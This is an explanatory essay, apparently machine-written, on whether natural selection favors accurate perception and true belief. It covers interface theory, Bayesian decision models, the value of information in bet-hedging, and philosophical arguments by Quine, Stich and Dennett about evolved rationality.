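# Whether natural selection favors accurate perception and true belief

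## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Evolutionary biologists, psychologists and philosophers all ask whether natural selection favors accurate perception and true belief. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms leave offspring become more common over generations. Many perception researchers infer that the eyes, ears and brains it has produced must give animals a broadly true picture of their surroundings, since an animal with a false picture would walk off cliffs and eat poisonous berries. Others draw the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote that the main function of a nervous system is to get the body's parts where they should be for the organism to survive, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) set her remark beside those of researchers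 who expect selection to produce accuracy, and call the disagreement a standoff.

Natural selection depends on how many descendants organisms leave, and a belief affects that number mainly by changing behavior. Suppose two birds leave the same poisonous berry alone, one because it believes the berry is poisonous and the other because it believes the berry is a pebble. Selection favors neither bird on that occasion. The difference in belief matters only when it leads to different acts. Birds swallow grit to grind their food, so the second bird may one day swallow the berry. The question is therefore how often true and false beliefs lead to different acts and, when they do, whether the true beliefs lead to more descendants.

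### Perceiving, believing and acting

Arguments on this subject often fail to distinguish what an organism perceives, what it believes or infers, and what it does. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that a person can know for certain that the lines are equal and still see one as longer. If asked to cut string to match each line, that person may well cut two equal pieces. The percept is false, the belief is true, and the act follows the belief. Conversely, a traveler may see a level plain correctly, infer that the whole earth is flat, and still find the way home.

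A result about one of these stages therefore does not carry over to the others. Even if selection distorts percepts, inference might correct the distortion, and an animal can act as if danger were everywhere without believing that it is.

### Fitness, payoff and representation

Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success. According to the entry on fitness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the success of Darwin's explanation depends on what the term means, because if it meant the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Also, if lightning killed one of two identical twins, the survivor would count as fitter. The propensity interpretation avoids these problems by defining fitness as a tendency to leave offspring.

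Measuring that tendency is harder. In *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Pence and Ramsey attribute the best-known counterexamples to the propensity interpretation to its traditional measure, the expected number of offspring, and propose a replacement. Averages can mislead. Suppose one annual plant leaves two offspring every year, and another leaves four in good years and none in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally common, the two have the same average, but a single bad year ends the second line. Models of the evolution of perception mostly ignore this problem and count a strategy as fitter if it collects more payoff on average.

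A payoff function gives the fitness that a given organism, in a given condition and doing a given kind of action, gains from each state of the world. Prakash and colleagues illustrate this with eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala, poison a hungry person, and offer nothing to a koala or person that has eaten and wants to mate. Once the organism, its condition and the kind of action are fixed, the payoff is a function f from world states W to payoff values V. Because the payoff depends on both the leaf and the animal, an animal could in principle track the payoff of leaves without tracking much else about them.

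An organism represents the world through internal states that stand for states of the world. Formally, a representation is a map from the set of world states to a set of internal states. If the map sends two world states to the same internal state, the organism cannot tell them apart from that representation alone, no matter how it processes the information. The information in a representation depends only on how it groups world states, so an organism that sees ripe fruit as red and unripe fruit as green has the same information as one that sees ripe fruit as green and unripe fruit as red.

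### Three senses of "veridical"

"Veridical" means accurate, but the literature uses it in at least three senses. In the most demanding sense, a representation has a different internal state for every state of the world. Nobody thinks any animal perceives the whole world this way.

A representation can also be accurate by preserving structure, which means that relations among world states, such as larger and smaller, correspond to relations among internal states. Mathematicians call such a map a homomorphism. For example, the perceived loudness of a 3,000-hertz tone grows roughly as the 0.67 power of sound pressure, so doubling the pressure makes the tone sound about 1.6 times as loud. Perceived loudness preserves the order of the pressures even though it isn't proportional to them.

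The remaining sense is ecological veridicality. Dalla Riva's preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, which considers the question for machine learning as well as evolution, defines it relative to the range of tasks an organism faces. A representation may merge two world states only if no task that matters requires telling them apart. This definition also allows representations with needless detail, but *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the simplest representation meeting the condition keeps exactly the distinctions the tasks require.

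Berke and colleagues describe an imaginary frog that illustrates the differences. Its eggs hatch only in moderately salty water, and it feeds on larvae that live mostly in fresh water. A simplified version of the frog's world has four pools: fresh, faintly brackish, strongly brackish and salt. Eggs hatch in the two brackish pools.

| How the frog groups the pools | Keeps every distinction | Preserves the order of salinity | Keeps what egg-laying requires | Keeps what laying and feeding require |
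|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pool separate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fresh with faint; strong with salt | no | yes | no | no |
| Faint with strong; fresh with salt | no | no | yes | no |
| Fresh; faint with strong; salt | no | yes | yes | yes |

The frog in the second row perceives truly in the structural sense, since everything it sees as "saltier" is saltier, but it loses half its clutches because it can't make the distinction it needs. The frog in the third row confuses fresh water with salt water but never lays in the wrong pool. It uses an interface strategy, which groups world states by payoff and not by their real similarity. If it used pools only for laying eggs, it would also be ecologically veridical.

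So part of the dispute is about words. The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* is an exchange between critics and defenders of the view that perception is such an interface. Hummel, a critic, objects that the kinds of accuracy the theory rejects are straw men. The defenders reply that they tested an exhaustive classification of the possible definitions. But in the realist classes of that classification, perception either copies all or part of the world or preserves all its structures. Accuracy relative to a set of tasks is not among them, so the reply does not answer a critic who means accuracy in that sense.

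### From evidence to action

A representation does nothing for an organism until it leads to a choice. The usual model of that step begins with Bayes' rule, which turns evidence into probabilities. Write w for a state of the world and x for the evidence. Then

P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x).

P(w) is the prior, the probability of state w before the evidence. P(x | w) is the likelihood, the probability of evidence x if the state is w. The result, P(w | x), is the posterior, the probability of w after taking the evidence into account. The organism then compares its possible acts by expected payoff. An act's expected payoff is the sum, over all states, of its payoff in each state multiplied by that state's posterior probability.

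Suppose that 30 percent of the pools in a frog's range are suitable for its eggs, and that reeds grow beside 80 percent of the suitable pools and 20 percent of the others. The frog comes to a pool with reeds. Suitable pools with reeds make up 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 of all pools, and unsuitable pools with reeds make up 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The posterior probability that this pool is suitable is therefore 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent. Suppose also that a clutch produces ten surviving young in a suitable pool and none in an unsuitable one, while a pool farther away reliably produces seven. Laying here produces 6.3 young on average and moving on produces 7, so the frog should move on even though this pool is probably suitable.

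Choosing the most probable state is a different procedure from choosing the act that has the highest payoff. *Attracting Sets in Perceptual Networks* (2020) starts from the rule of picking the most probable interpretation, then introduces a payoff function and treats the evolution of perception as a search for strategies that maximize payoff. The fitness-beats-truth theorem, the best-known formal result in the debate, also concerns competition between two such procedures.

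The frog example shows that selection can leave large errors in an animal's estimates uncorrected. A frog that put the probability at 40 percent, or at 5, would also move on and leave just as many young, because any estimate below 70 percent leads to the same act. If a poorer pool, worth five young, replaced the dependable one, the frog that estimates 40 percent would move on when it should stay, and would leave 1.3 fewer young on average. An error in the estimate reduces the number of young only when the break-even point falls between the estimate and the true probability. This will happen more often to an animal whose choices are more varied.

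### Which distinctions, and how many

The amount of information a representation carries is not a good measure of its value. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, an unreviewed preprint, using a world small enough to check by hand. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The task is to name the left-hand digit, and the payoff is the share of correct answers. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information provided by the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so identifying the state completely takes two bits.

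One representation groups 00 with 01, and 10 with 11. It always narrows four possibilities to two, so it carries one bit. The left-hand digit is the same throughout each group, so an agent with this representation can answer correctly every time. Another representation groups 00 with 10 and gives 01 and 11 a category each. Half the time it identifies the state exactly, which is two bits, and half the time it leaves two possibilities, which is one bit, so it carries 1.5 bits on average. But the agent has to give the same answer for 00 and 10, and that answer is wrong for one of them, so it can score at most 75 percent. Only half a bit of this representation's information is about the left-hand digit, and the rest is about the right-hand digit.

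The frog example fits the same setup if the four codes stand for the pools, ordered from freshest to saltiest. Choosing where to lay eggs then means telling whether the two digits differ. The pools can be grouped by order of salinity or by payoff, and both groupings carry one bit. On this task, grouping by order scores 50 percent, no better than always giving the same answer, while grouping by payoff scores 100 percent.

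These results don't show that discarding information helps. If the one-bit representation's category of 10 and 11 is split in two, an agent can give both new categories the answer it gave before, so its best attainable score cannot fall, and on some other task the new distinction may raise it. In the four-state model, there are 135 comparisons where one representation splits the categories of another. The finer one had the higher best score in 90 of them and tied in the other 45. The 1.5-bit representation scored lower than the one-bit representation because it drops a distinction that the one-bit representation keeps. Such cases are a minority. When Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues counted each possible representation once and compared all pairs over every combination of their three tasks, the one with more information had the higher best score 296 times and the one with less 60 times. These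 counts come from a toy model in which payoff is accuracy at a task. Another model, linking the score to reproduction, would be needed to tell whether a representation would spread in a population.

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s, and it covers noisy senses as well as neat categories. One source of information is a garbling of another if someone with only the second source's signals could reproduce the first by scrambling them at random, without looking at the world again. Blackwell's theorem is that a source does at least as well as another in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs, exactly when the other is a garbling of it. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the easy half of the proof, which is that someone with the better source can scramble its signals and then follow whatever rule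 suited the worse one. The other half, that a source has this advantage in every problem only if the other is a garbling of it, is much harder to prove. Merging categories is one way of garbling, so it never raises the best attainable payoff.

If neither source is a garbling of the other, which one is more useful depends on the payoffs. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states. One act yields 1 in state 1, another yields 1 in state 2, and no act yields anything in state 0. A signal that is good at detecting state 0 carries about 0.66 bits about the world and gives an average payoff of 3/8. A signal that carries 0.31 bits gives an average payoff of 1/2, because it is better at detecting state 1, where the right act yields 1.

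All of these comparisons leave out the resources needed to maintain distinctions. If finer categories take more neurons or energy, a coarser representation can be better overall even though its best payoff is lower.

Five views of how selection acts on these possibilities have drawn the most debate. One is that selection favors accuracy, because an organism that perceives and reasons correctly acts better across the many situations it meets. Another is that selection can make reasoning systematically irrational, since organisms that violate the rules of logic or consistent choice may still leave more offspring than those that follow them. Interface theory, which the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman developed, holds that perception resembles a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide what lies behind them. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that anyone who accepts both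 evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, has a reason to distrust the faculties that produced those beliefs. Finally, some theorists propose that certain false beliefs are adaptations, which selection favored because of their effects.

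## The case that selection rewards accuracy

The best-known statement of the view that selection rewards accuracy comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die out before reproducing ...". An induction is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, argues that every reasonable expectation of this sort depends on resemblance, since we expect similar causes to have similar effects. But any two things are alike in countless ways. A bird that sorted berries by their distance from the nearest stone would learn nothing useful from a berry that made it ill, whereas a bird that sorted them by color and taste might. Our sense of similarity fits nature well enough for everyday inductions to succeed, and Quine says it is presumably a product of natural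 selection (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

Other philosophers went further. Nanay (2023) lists several in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, including Jerry Fodor, who had little sympathy for evolutionary arguments but wrote that organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous". Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987 that natural selection "guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true". In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) treat the same idea as a default presumption and look for exceptions.

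The philosopher Stephen Stich rejects the argument but sets it out more carefully than its defenders did. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), he reconstructs it as follows. Organisms with a higher ratio of true beliefs to false ones generally cope better and outcompete others of their species, so selection favors ways of inferring that generally produce true beliefs. Such ways of inferring are rational, so selection favors rational inference.

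The argument concerns ways of forming beliefs, not single beliefs. In Nanay's example, someone who correctly believes that a tiger is in front of him, but also believes that tigers love to be teased, will probably die. Someone who mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger, and also believes that tigers are delicious, will get a good meal. Two errors can cancel out on one occasion, as they do with the cake. But an animal's beliefs about what is in front of it combine with many other beliefs over its life, so a mechanism that often gets them wrong would need a matching error each time to produce useful behavior.

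Vision scientists have made the same assumption about perception. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues collect examples in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which argues against the assumption. David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* shaped the field, described visual systems as gradually evolving to represent "progressively more objective aspects of the visual world". Stephen Palmer wrote in 1999 that "vision is useful precisely because it is so accurate". Pizlo and his co-authors compared perception without accuracy to physics without the conservation laws.

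The standard theory of vision shows why these scientists found the assumption natural. Many three-dimensional scenes can produce the same flat image on the retina, so the visual system uses prior assumptions to choose among them, such as that light comes from above and that objects tend to be compact and symmetrical. These assumptions help because they are usually correct. On this theory, an animal whose assumptions matched how often different scenes occur in its surroundings would misjudge fewer of them, and selection would tend to spread its assumptions.

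### What free evidence is worth

Neither Quine's remark nor Palmer's proves that accuracy is useful, but a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 comes closer. An agent who can look at evidence before choosing, without losing anything by looking, should expect to do at least as well as if it chose without looking. Blackwell's theorem compares any two sources of information, and Good's covers the case where one of them provides no information.

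Write u(a, w) for the payoff of act a in state w. Without evidence, the agent's best expected payoff is

max over a of Σ_w P(w) u(a, w).

Call the act that achieves it a*. If the agent looks first, it can choose a different act for each piece of evidence x, and it expects

Σ_x P(x) [max over a of Σ_w P(w | x) u(a, w)].

An agent that looks before acting could still do a*, the act it would choose without looking, whatever it saw. This has the same expected payoff as not looking, because the posteriors, averaged over everything the agent might see, equal the prior. Choosing the best act for each observation x can't have a lower expected payoff than always choosing a*, and it has a higher one if the agent might see something that makes another act preferable to a*.

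Whether the frog gains by looking for reeds depends on how many young the dependable pool farther away produces. Suppose it produces five instead of seven. A frog that ignores reeds expects 0.30 × 10 = 3 young from staying, so it always moves on and gets five. A frog that stays at pools with reeds and moves on from the others averages 0.24 × 10 + 0.62 × 5 = 5.5, so looking adds an average of half a young frog per clutch. With the original seven, the frog should move on with or without reeds, and looking adds nothing.

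Biologists have adapted the theorem by replacing payoffs with reproductive values. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* credits McNamara and Dall with showing that the reproductive value of information is never negative, but adds that this result, too, holds only when getting the information does not itself reduce fitness.

The theorem also measures expected payoff by the agent's own probabilities, so an animal that badly misjudges what reeds indicate may lose by paying attention to them. Applying the theorem to evolution therefore means assuming that selection has already fitted the animal's responses to the true frequencies. The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't react to the agent's looking. Among rivals, an animal can lose by being better informed if the others know that it is and change their behavior.

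### Seeds in wet and dry years

Because reproduction compounds, we can state the value of accuracy more exactly. For example, an annual plant might live in a place where 70 percent of years are wet. Some of its seeds can grow only in a wet year and the others only in a dry one. Each seed that suits the year leaves four new seeds, and the rest die. Lineages differ in the proportion of each kind they produce.

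| Mix of seeds | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Average of the yearly multipliers | Doublings per year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wet-year seeds | ×4 | ×0 | 2.80 | extinct |
| 70% wet, 30% dry | ×2.8 | ×1.2 | 2.32 | 1.119 |
| 50% wet, 50% dry | ×2 | ×2 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| Always the right seed | ×4 | ×4 | 4.00 | 2.000 |

Arithmetic averages are misleading here too, since the lineage with only wet-year seeds has the highest average yearly multiplier of any lineage without a forecast. A population's size after many years depends on the product of its yearly multipliers, so its long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. In base 2, this average is the number of doublings per year.

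Without a forecast, the best mix of seeds matches the true frequency of wet years. A lineage that produces equal numbers of each seed falls behind a 70/30 lineage by 0.119 doublings per year. If the two began at the same size, the 70/30 lineage would typically be about 61 times as numerous after 50 years. *The Physics of Life* (2025) traces the rule to J. L. Kelly, who derived it for a gambler dividing his money among possible outcomes. Biologists call the plant's version bet-hedging.

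The loss has a general formula. If p is the true probability of each kind of year and q is the share of seeds that the lineage stakes on it, the lineage loses

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

doublings per year. Here it is 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.119. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and use it to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if the bet equals the true frequencies.

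The loss from lacking a forecast doesn't depend on how many seeds a success yields. Suppose a wet-year success leaves w₁ seeds and a dry-year success leaves w₂. In *The fitness value of information*, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann show that a lineage without a forecast grows at best at p₁ log(p₁w₁) + p₂ log(p₂w₂), and one with a perfect forecast grows at p₁ log w₁ + p₂ log w₂. Subtracting the first rate from the second cancels w₁ and w₂ and leaves only the uncertainty about the year, which the forecast removes. For the plant, this uncertainty is 0.881 bits, so the forecast is worth 0.881 extra doublings per year.

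Imperfect forecasts work in a similar way. Suppose a sign in the soil is right 80 percent of the time, in wet years and dry ones alike. After a "wet" sign, the probability of a wet year is 90 percent, so the best lineage produces 90 percent wet-year seeds. After a "dry" sign, it produces 37 percent wet-year seeds. Using the sign adds 0.236 doublings per year to the lineage's growth, a factor of about 3,600 over 50 years. The yearly gain equals the mutual information between the sign and the weather, the average amount by which seeing the sign reduces uncertainty about the weather.

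The equality holds because the wrong seed always dies. If wrong seeds sometimes survive, a lineage without a forecast loses less, so it has less to gain from one. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in 2010 that mutual information is then an upper bound on the forecast's value. If both kinds of seed do equally well every year, the soil sign still carries 0.236 bits about the weather but is worth nothing. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) relaxes two other assumptions and finds that the value still doesn't depend on the payoffs, although more general quantities replace mutual information.

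The bound also assumes that the whole lineage sees the same sign. Suppose instead that each seed reads the soil with its own independent errors and grows into the form suited to its reading. In every year 80 percent of the seeds are right, and the lineage gains 0.559 doublings per year over the best mix without a sign, more than twice the mutual information. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) prove in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that the average fitness gain from individually sensed signals always exceeds their mutual information, because selection favors the individuals that happened to sense correctly.

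Sensing may still do worse than guessing. In 2005, Kussell and Leibler modeled cells that either detect a change in their environment and respond, or switch at random between forms. If the environment changes rarely, random switching can do better, because the cells don't have to maintain sensors that they seldom use. The best switching rates then reflect the statistics of the changes, so the population is fitted to its environment even though no cell detects anything.

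The fitness gained from added information also diminishes. In a model of a bacterial cell's metabolism, *From bit to it* calculates how far the cell's growth falls short of the maximum when its information about the surrounding glucose is incomplete. Each added bit halves the shortfall, so the tenth bit adds about one five-hundredth as much growth as the first. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) also finds that added information is worth less the more a system already has, with an infinite initial value when it has none. These models suggest that selection strongly favors rough accuracy but only weakly favors refining it. In a finite population, chance can outweigh a sufficiently small selective advantage.

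### Selection as Bayesian updating

If a 70/30 lineage and a 50/50 lineage start with equal numbers, after one wet year the first has multiplied by 2.8 and the second by 2, so the first makes up 58 percent of the population. If a dry year follows, its share falls to 46 percent. A statistician who began with equal confidence in two hypotheses, that 70 percent of years are wet and that 50 percent are, would get the same percentages for the first hypothesis by applying Bayes' rule to those two years.

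The two formulas have the same form:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

posterior = prior × likelihood / probability of the evidence.

In the discrete replicator equation, the standard description of how selection changes the frequencies of types, a type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis in Bayesian updating. Its fitness in a given year corresponds to the likelihood of that year's conditions under the hypothesis. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) uses this correspondence to argue that selection amplifies the type with the most accurate probabilistic model of its environment. Every other type grows more slowly, by an amount that depends on the divergence between its model and the true frequencies of environmental conditions.

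This is perhaps the strongest statement of the case for accuracy, but it is easy to read too much into it, because the updating happens only at the level of the population. When the 70/30 lineage reaches 98 percent of the plants, each plant still produces the mix it inherited, and no plant has changed its estimate of anything. A plant's "model" here is a description of how its growth varies with the weather.

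Also, selection matches each type's share of seeds to the true frequencies only under certain payoffs. If wet-year seeds left two offspring in dry years instead of dying, a lineage with only wet-year seeds would average 1.70 doublings per year, against 1.45 for the 70/30 mix, and no other mix would do better. Selection would then favor a lineage that behaves as if every year were wet, although 30 percent are dry.

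### Traders with accurate beliefs

Economists have asked a similar question about markets. If traders with false beliefs lose money to traders with true ones, wealth should gradually shift to those with true beliefs. In papers published in 1992 and 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied when this happens.

Their 2006 result concerns complete markets, where traders can bet on every eventuality. If traders plan sensibly given their beliefs, and the economy's resources neither vanish nor grow without limit, then attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in the long run. Each trader has an index, log β − D(p ‖ q), where q is now the trader's beliefs and β is the discount factor, the weight the trader gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. A trader's share of consumption shrinks toward zero if anyone else has a higher index. If all traders are equally patient, those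 with the most accurate beliefs eventually account for almost all consumption.

However, patience can outweigh accuracy. For example, one trader might know that 70 percent of years are wet and have a discount factor of 0.90, while another believes the proportion is 50 percent and has a discount factor of 0.98. In natural logarithms, the accurate trader's index is −0.105 and the mistaken trader's is −0.102, so the mistaken trader wins narrowly because he saves more.

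If traders can't bet on every possible outcome, false beliefs can be an advantage. An error that leads a trader to save more than he otherwise would may let him outlast a trader whose beliefs are correct. In the 1992 paper, traders follow fixed investment rules, and those who come closest to maximizing the growth of their wealth do best. A trader with true beliefs but an unsuitable attitude to risk can lose to one whose mistakes bring him closer to that maximum.

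### When to respond to a cue

An organism needs accurate information about its surroundings only if it does better by varying its behavior than by doing the same thing everywhere. In the 1990s, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used signal detection theory to work out when varying behavior is better. Elliott Sober similarly compared learning with what he called a priori prejudice in 1994.

Some water fleas grow protective spines when they detect chemicals that predators release. Suppose that a proportion p of ponds contain predators, that spines save A offspring in those ponds, and that they cost B offspring in the others. The chemical cue is present in a proportion h of the dangerous ponds and a proportion f of the safe ones, with h greater than f. Growing spines in response to the cue beats both always growing them and never growing them if

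h / f > (1 − p)B / (pA) > (1 − h) / (1 − f).

The middle term compares the stakes in safe ponds with those in dangerous ones, weighting each by how common that kind of pond is. The outer terms depend only on how good the cue is. As the cue gets better, they move apart, and responding to it is beneficial over a wider range of conditions.

Suppose predators live in 20 percent of ponds, growing spines in a safe pond reduces a flea's offspring by two, and the cue is present in 60 percent of dangerous ponds and 40 percent of safe ones. If spines save ten offspring in a dangerous pond, a flea that grows them only when the cue is present averages 0.56 more offspring than one that never grows them. A flea that always grows them averages 0.40 more. If spines save 20 offspring, always growing them adds 2.40 and following the cue adds only 1.76. If they save five, never growing them is best. These results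 are consistent with Good's theorem, because a flea that can detect the cue can also ignore it. But if detecting the cue reduces offspring by even 0.2, following it is worse in all three cases than always or never growing spines, whichever is better.

Selection therefore favors accuracy when conditions vary, the best response differs between them, the available cues are good, and neither kind of error is so harmless that always responding the same way works best. Godfrey-Smith also distinguished two ways in which a mechanism that forms beliefs can be reliable. The animal may usually be right when it believes there is food, or it may usually believe there is food when there is some. Improving one kind of reliability often worsens the other. Nanay observes that an animal whose food is very scarce needs the second kind, while an animal surrounded by poisonous look-alikes needs the first. He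 concludes that selection doesn't favor either kind everywhere, and so doesn't favor correct representation in general. It is also disputed whether a difference in harm between the two errors distorts what animals believe or only what they do.

### Bets and beliefs

A critic can accept all of these theorems, which show that selection rewards bets that fit the true frequencies and responses that differ where the payoffs differ. The mathematics applies fully to seeds, which have no beliefs. An animal that grouped states of the world by payoff, as interface theory proposes, could also make the best available bets without perceiving how those states resemble one another.

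One way to close the gap is to hold that beliefs are just the states we attribute to something to predict its behavior successfully. Dennett (1981) takes this view in *True Believers*. He attributes beliefs, in an increasingly thin sense, to clams, thermostats and apple trees, and describes some apple varieties as cautious about concluding that it is spring. He also says that evolution designed human beings to believe what they ought to believe. But his rule for attributing beliefs is to assign a creature all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Beliefs we attribute by this rule will be mostly true whatever selection favors, and false ones need a special explanation.

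Dennett thinks the claim that most beliefs are true is nearly trivial, once one separates beliefs from what he calls opinions, which are commitments to the truth of a formulated sentence. His example is the Greek philosopher Democritus, who had an enormous number of true beliefs about matters such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals, even if his entire physics was false. So if selection guarantees truth in this sense, the guarantee covers everyday matters like these but not physics.

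Nanay offers a narrower defense. He argues that selection favors reliable mechanisms for representing the properties an animal must represent to act, though it doesn't favor accuracy in general. To pick up an apple, an animal has to represent the apple's position, size and weight. If it gets the position wrong, its hand misses the apple, and if it gets the size wrong, its hand may not open wide enough. These properties are relative to the animal, such as where the apple is relative to its body and how large it is compared with its hand. An animal could represent all of them correctly and still be wrong about what an apple is.

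## The case that evolved reasoning can be systematically irrational

An animal can represent an apple's position correctly without reasoning, so Nanay's defense of accurate representation leaves open whether selection also favors good inference. Stich (1990) argues in *The Fragmentation of Reason* that it need not, criticizing writers who hold that widespread irrationality is biologically or conceptually impossible. Their biological argument requires both that evolution produces organisms whose systems are close to optimal and that a close-to-optimal system for forming beliefs reasons rationally. If either premise is false, the fact that humans evolved doesn't show that they reason well.

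### Whether evolution produces near-optimal minds

Evolution depends on chance as well as selection. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise it disappears, usually within a few generations, because its few carriers happen not to pass it on. A mutation that slightly improved reasoning could therefore have arisen many times and been lost each time.

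Genes also often affect more than one trait, and selection acts on the combined effect. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease, so the gene persists where malaria is common. A gene that improved resistance to infection could likewise spread while making its carriers reason a little worse. And selection can spread only variants that occur. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. The octopus eye has no blind spot, but no series of small improvements has reversed this arrangement in vertebrates.

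These cautions apply equally to eyes and wings, which nonetheless work well. A defender of the first premise can reply that very bad reasoning would reduce fitness by much more than 1 percent, and that selection generally removes large defects.

Culture raises a separate problem, since selection among genes can improve only what organisms inherit. Stich compares reasoning to language. French and Korean speakers have different grammars in their heads, and nobody thinks natural selection explains the difference. If people likewise learn their ways of reasoning from those around them, selection may have shaped the ability to learn them without determining which ones people learn. How far reasoning resembles language in this respect is an empirical question.

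### Methods that are often wrong and still pay

Stich's main objection to the link between fitness and truth comes from experiments on rats by John Garcia and his co-workers. They gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavor and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavor, and other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats didn't learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of an unusual size. Rats that ate two foods before falling ill tended to avoid the unfamiliar one, even if they had eaten the other more recently.

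The rat behaves as though it has inferred that the flavor caused its illness, which is always false in the laboratory. Stich suspects the inference is usually false in the wild too, because most illnesses probably come from viruses and bacteria that aren't carried in distinctively flavored food. He has no data on this and says he doesn't need any. A biologist wouldn't be puzzled if his guess were right, since avoiding harmless food usually harms a rat much less than eating poison does.

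But the behavior doesn't show what the rat believes. A rat that put the chance of poison at 20 percent would also avoid the food, just as the frog should leave a pool that is probably suitable. Stich anticipates the objection that an aversion isn't a belief, and replies that selection could equally favor inferences that are usually wrong but right when it matters most. That possibility is enough for his argument, though the rats are not a clear example of it.

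Stich has a different objection to the step from reliable reasoning to rational reasoning. A certain toad learns in one trial to avoid a noxious millipede, yet it will go on eating BB pellets rolled past it until it is full. Its rule for recognizing food is generally accurate where it evolved, but fails badly with pellets. Stich admits that it is unclear what would count as rational for a toad, so he turns to people. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross describe a tendency to expect causes to resemble their effects, and suggest that this is why the Azande of central Africa treated ringworm with fowl excrement, which looks like it. Stich allows that the habit may have served hunter-gatherers well, but thinks that anyone who uses it to find the cause of cancer reasons badly.

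If Stich is right, we cannot tell whether humans reason well or badly just from knowing that they evolved. Chance, linked traits and the resources that thinking uses might lead selection to leave a flaw in place, but they don't show that any particular flaw exists. To show that humans are irrational, one would have to study how they reason, and two philosophers have argued that no such study could succeed.

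### Whether an experiment could show irrationality

Dennett's argument builds on his account of how we attribute beliefs. He holds that we have to assume a believer is rational in order to say what they believe. Describing someone as systematically irrational therefore undermines itself, because it removes our grounds for attributing beliefs to them. On this view, since inference consists in forming beliefs from other beliefs, a creature that didn't reason rationally would not be inferring at all.

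Stich answers that we describe inconsistent people all the time. In his view, when we attribute beliefs to people, we assume only that they are relevantly similar to us. We can easily describe someone who makes a common error because we can imagine making it ourselves. But if someone appears to believe a blatant contradiction, such as that it is both raining and not raining, we suspect that we have misunderstood, because we can't imagine making that mistake. Dennett uses this suspicion as evidence that everyone who has beliefs is rational, but Stich's account explains it without implying that.

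L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that logicians and probability theorists can justify their principles of good reasoning only by fitting them to people's intuitions about particular cases. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason would use the same intuitions in the same way, and so would arrive at the same principles. On Cohen's account, people still make mistakes through inattention or poor memory, just as fluent speakers produce ungrammatical sentences, but their underlying ability to reason can't be faulty.

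Stich objects that people may differ in this underlying ability, as they do in their grammar. If they do, Cohen's method yields several sets of principles and gives no way to choose among them. Treating each person's principles as right for that person would excuse any stupid inference that came naturally to someone, and following the majority would count a widespread error as correct. Stich proposes instead that we judge inferences by the principles that experts in reasoning accept after reflection. This explains why many people stop trusting their own intuitions about statistics once they learn what statisticians think. It also makes the standard depend on who counts as an expert, and experts disagree about some of the problems psychologists have used.

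In *Without Good Reason* (1996), the philosopher Edward Stein examined the arguments for and against human rationality and concluded that cognitive science, not conceptual analysis, has to settle the question.

### What the experiments found

Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half covered, and asked them which covered halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, since only these could break the rule. Of 128 university students, 5 got it right. Many chose the card with a circle on the right, although it could not break the rule whatever was on its left. When the experimenters uncovered a card that did break the rule, many participants agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that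 they had not needed to see that card.

The same logical problem becomes easy with different content. In a version where the rule was that any sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people answered correctly. Leda Cosmides proposed in 1989 that people do well on rules about what someone must do to earn a benefit, because selection produced a specialized ability to detect cheats. If she is right, evolution made people good at some logical problems and left them poor at others with the same form.

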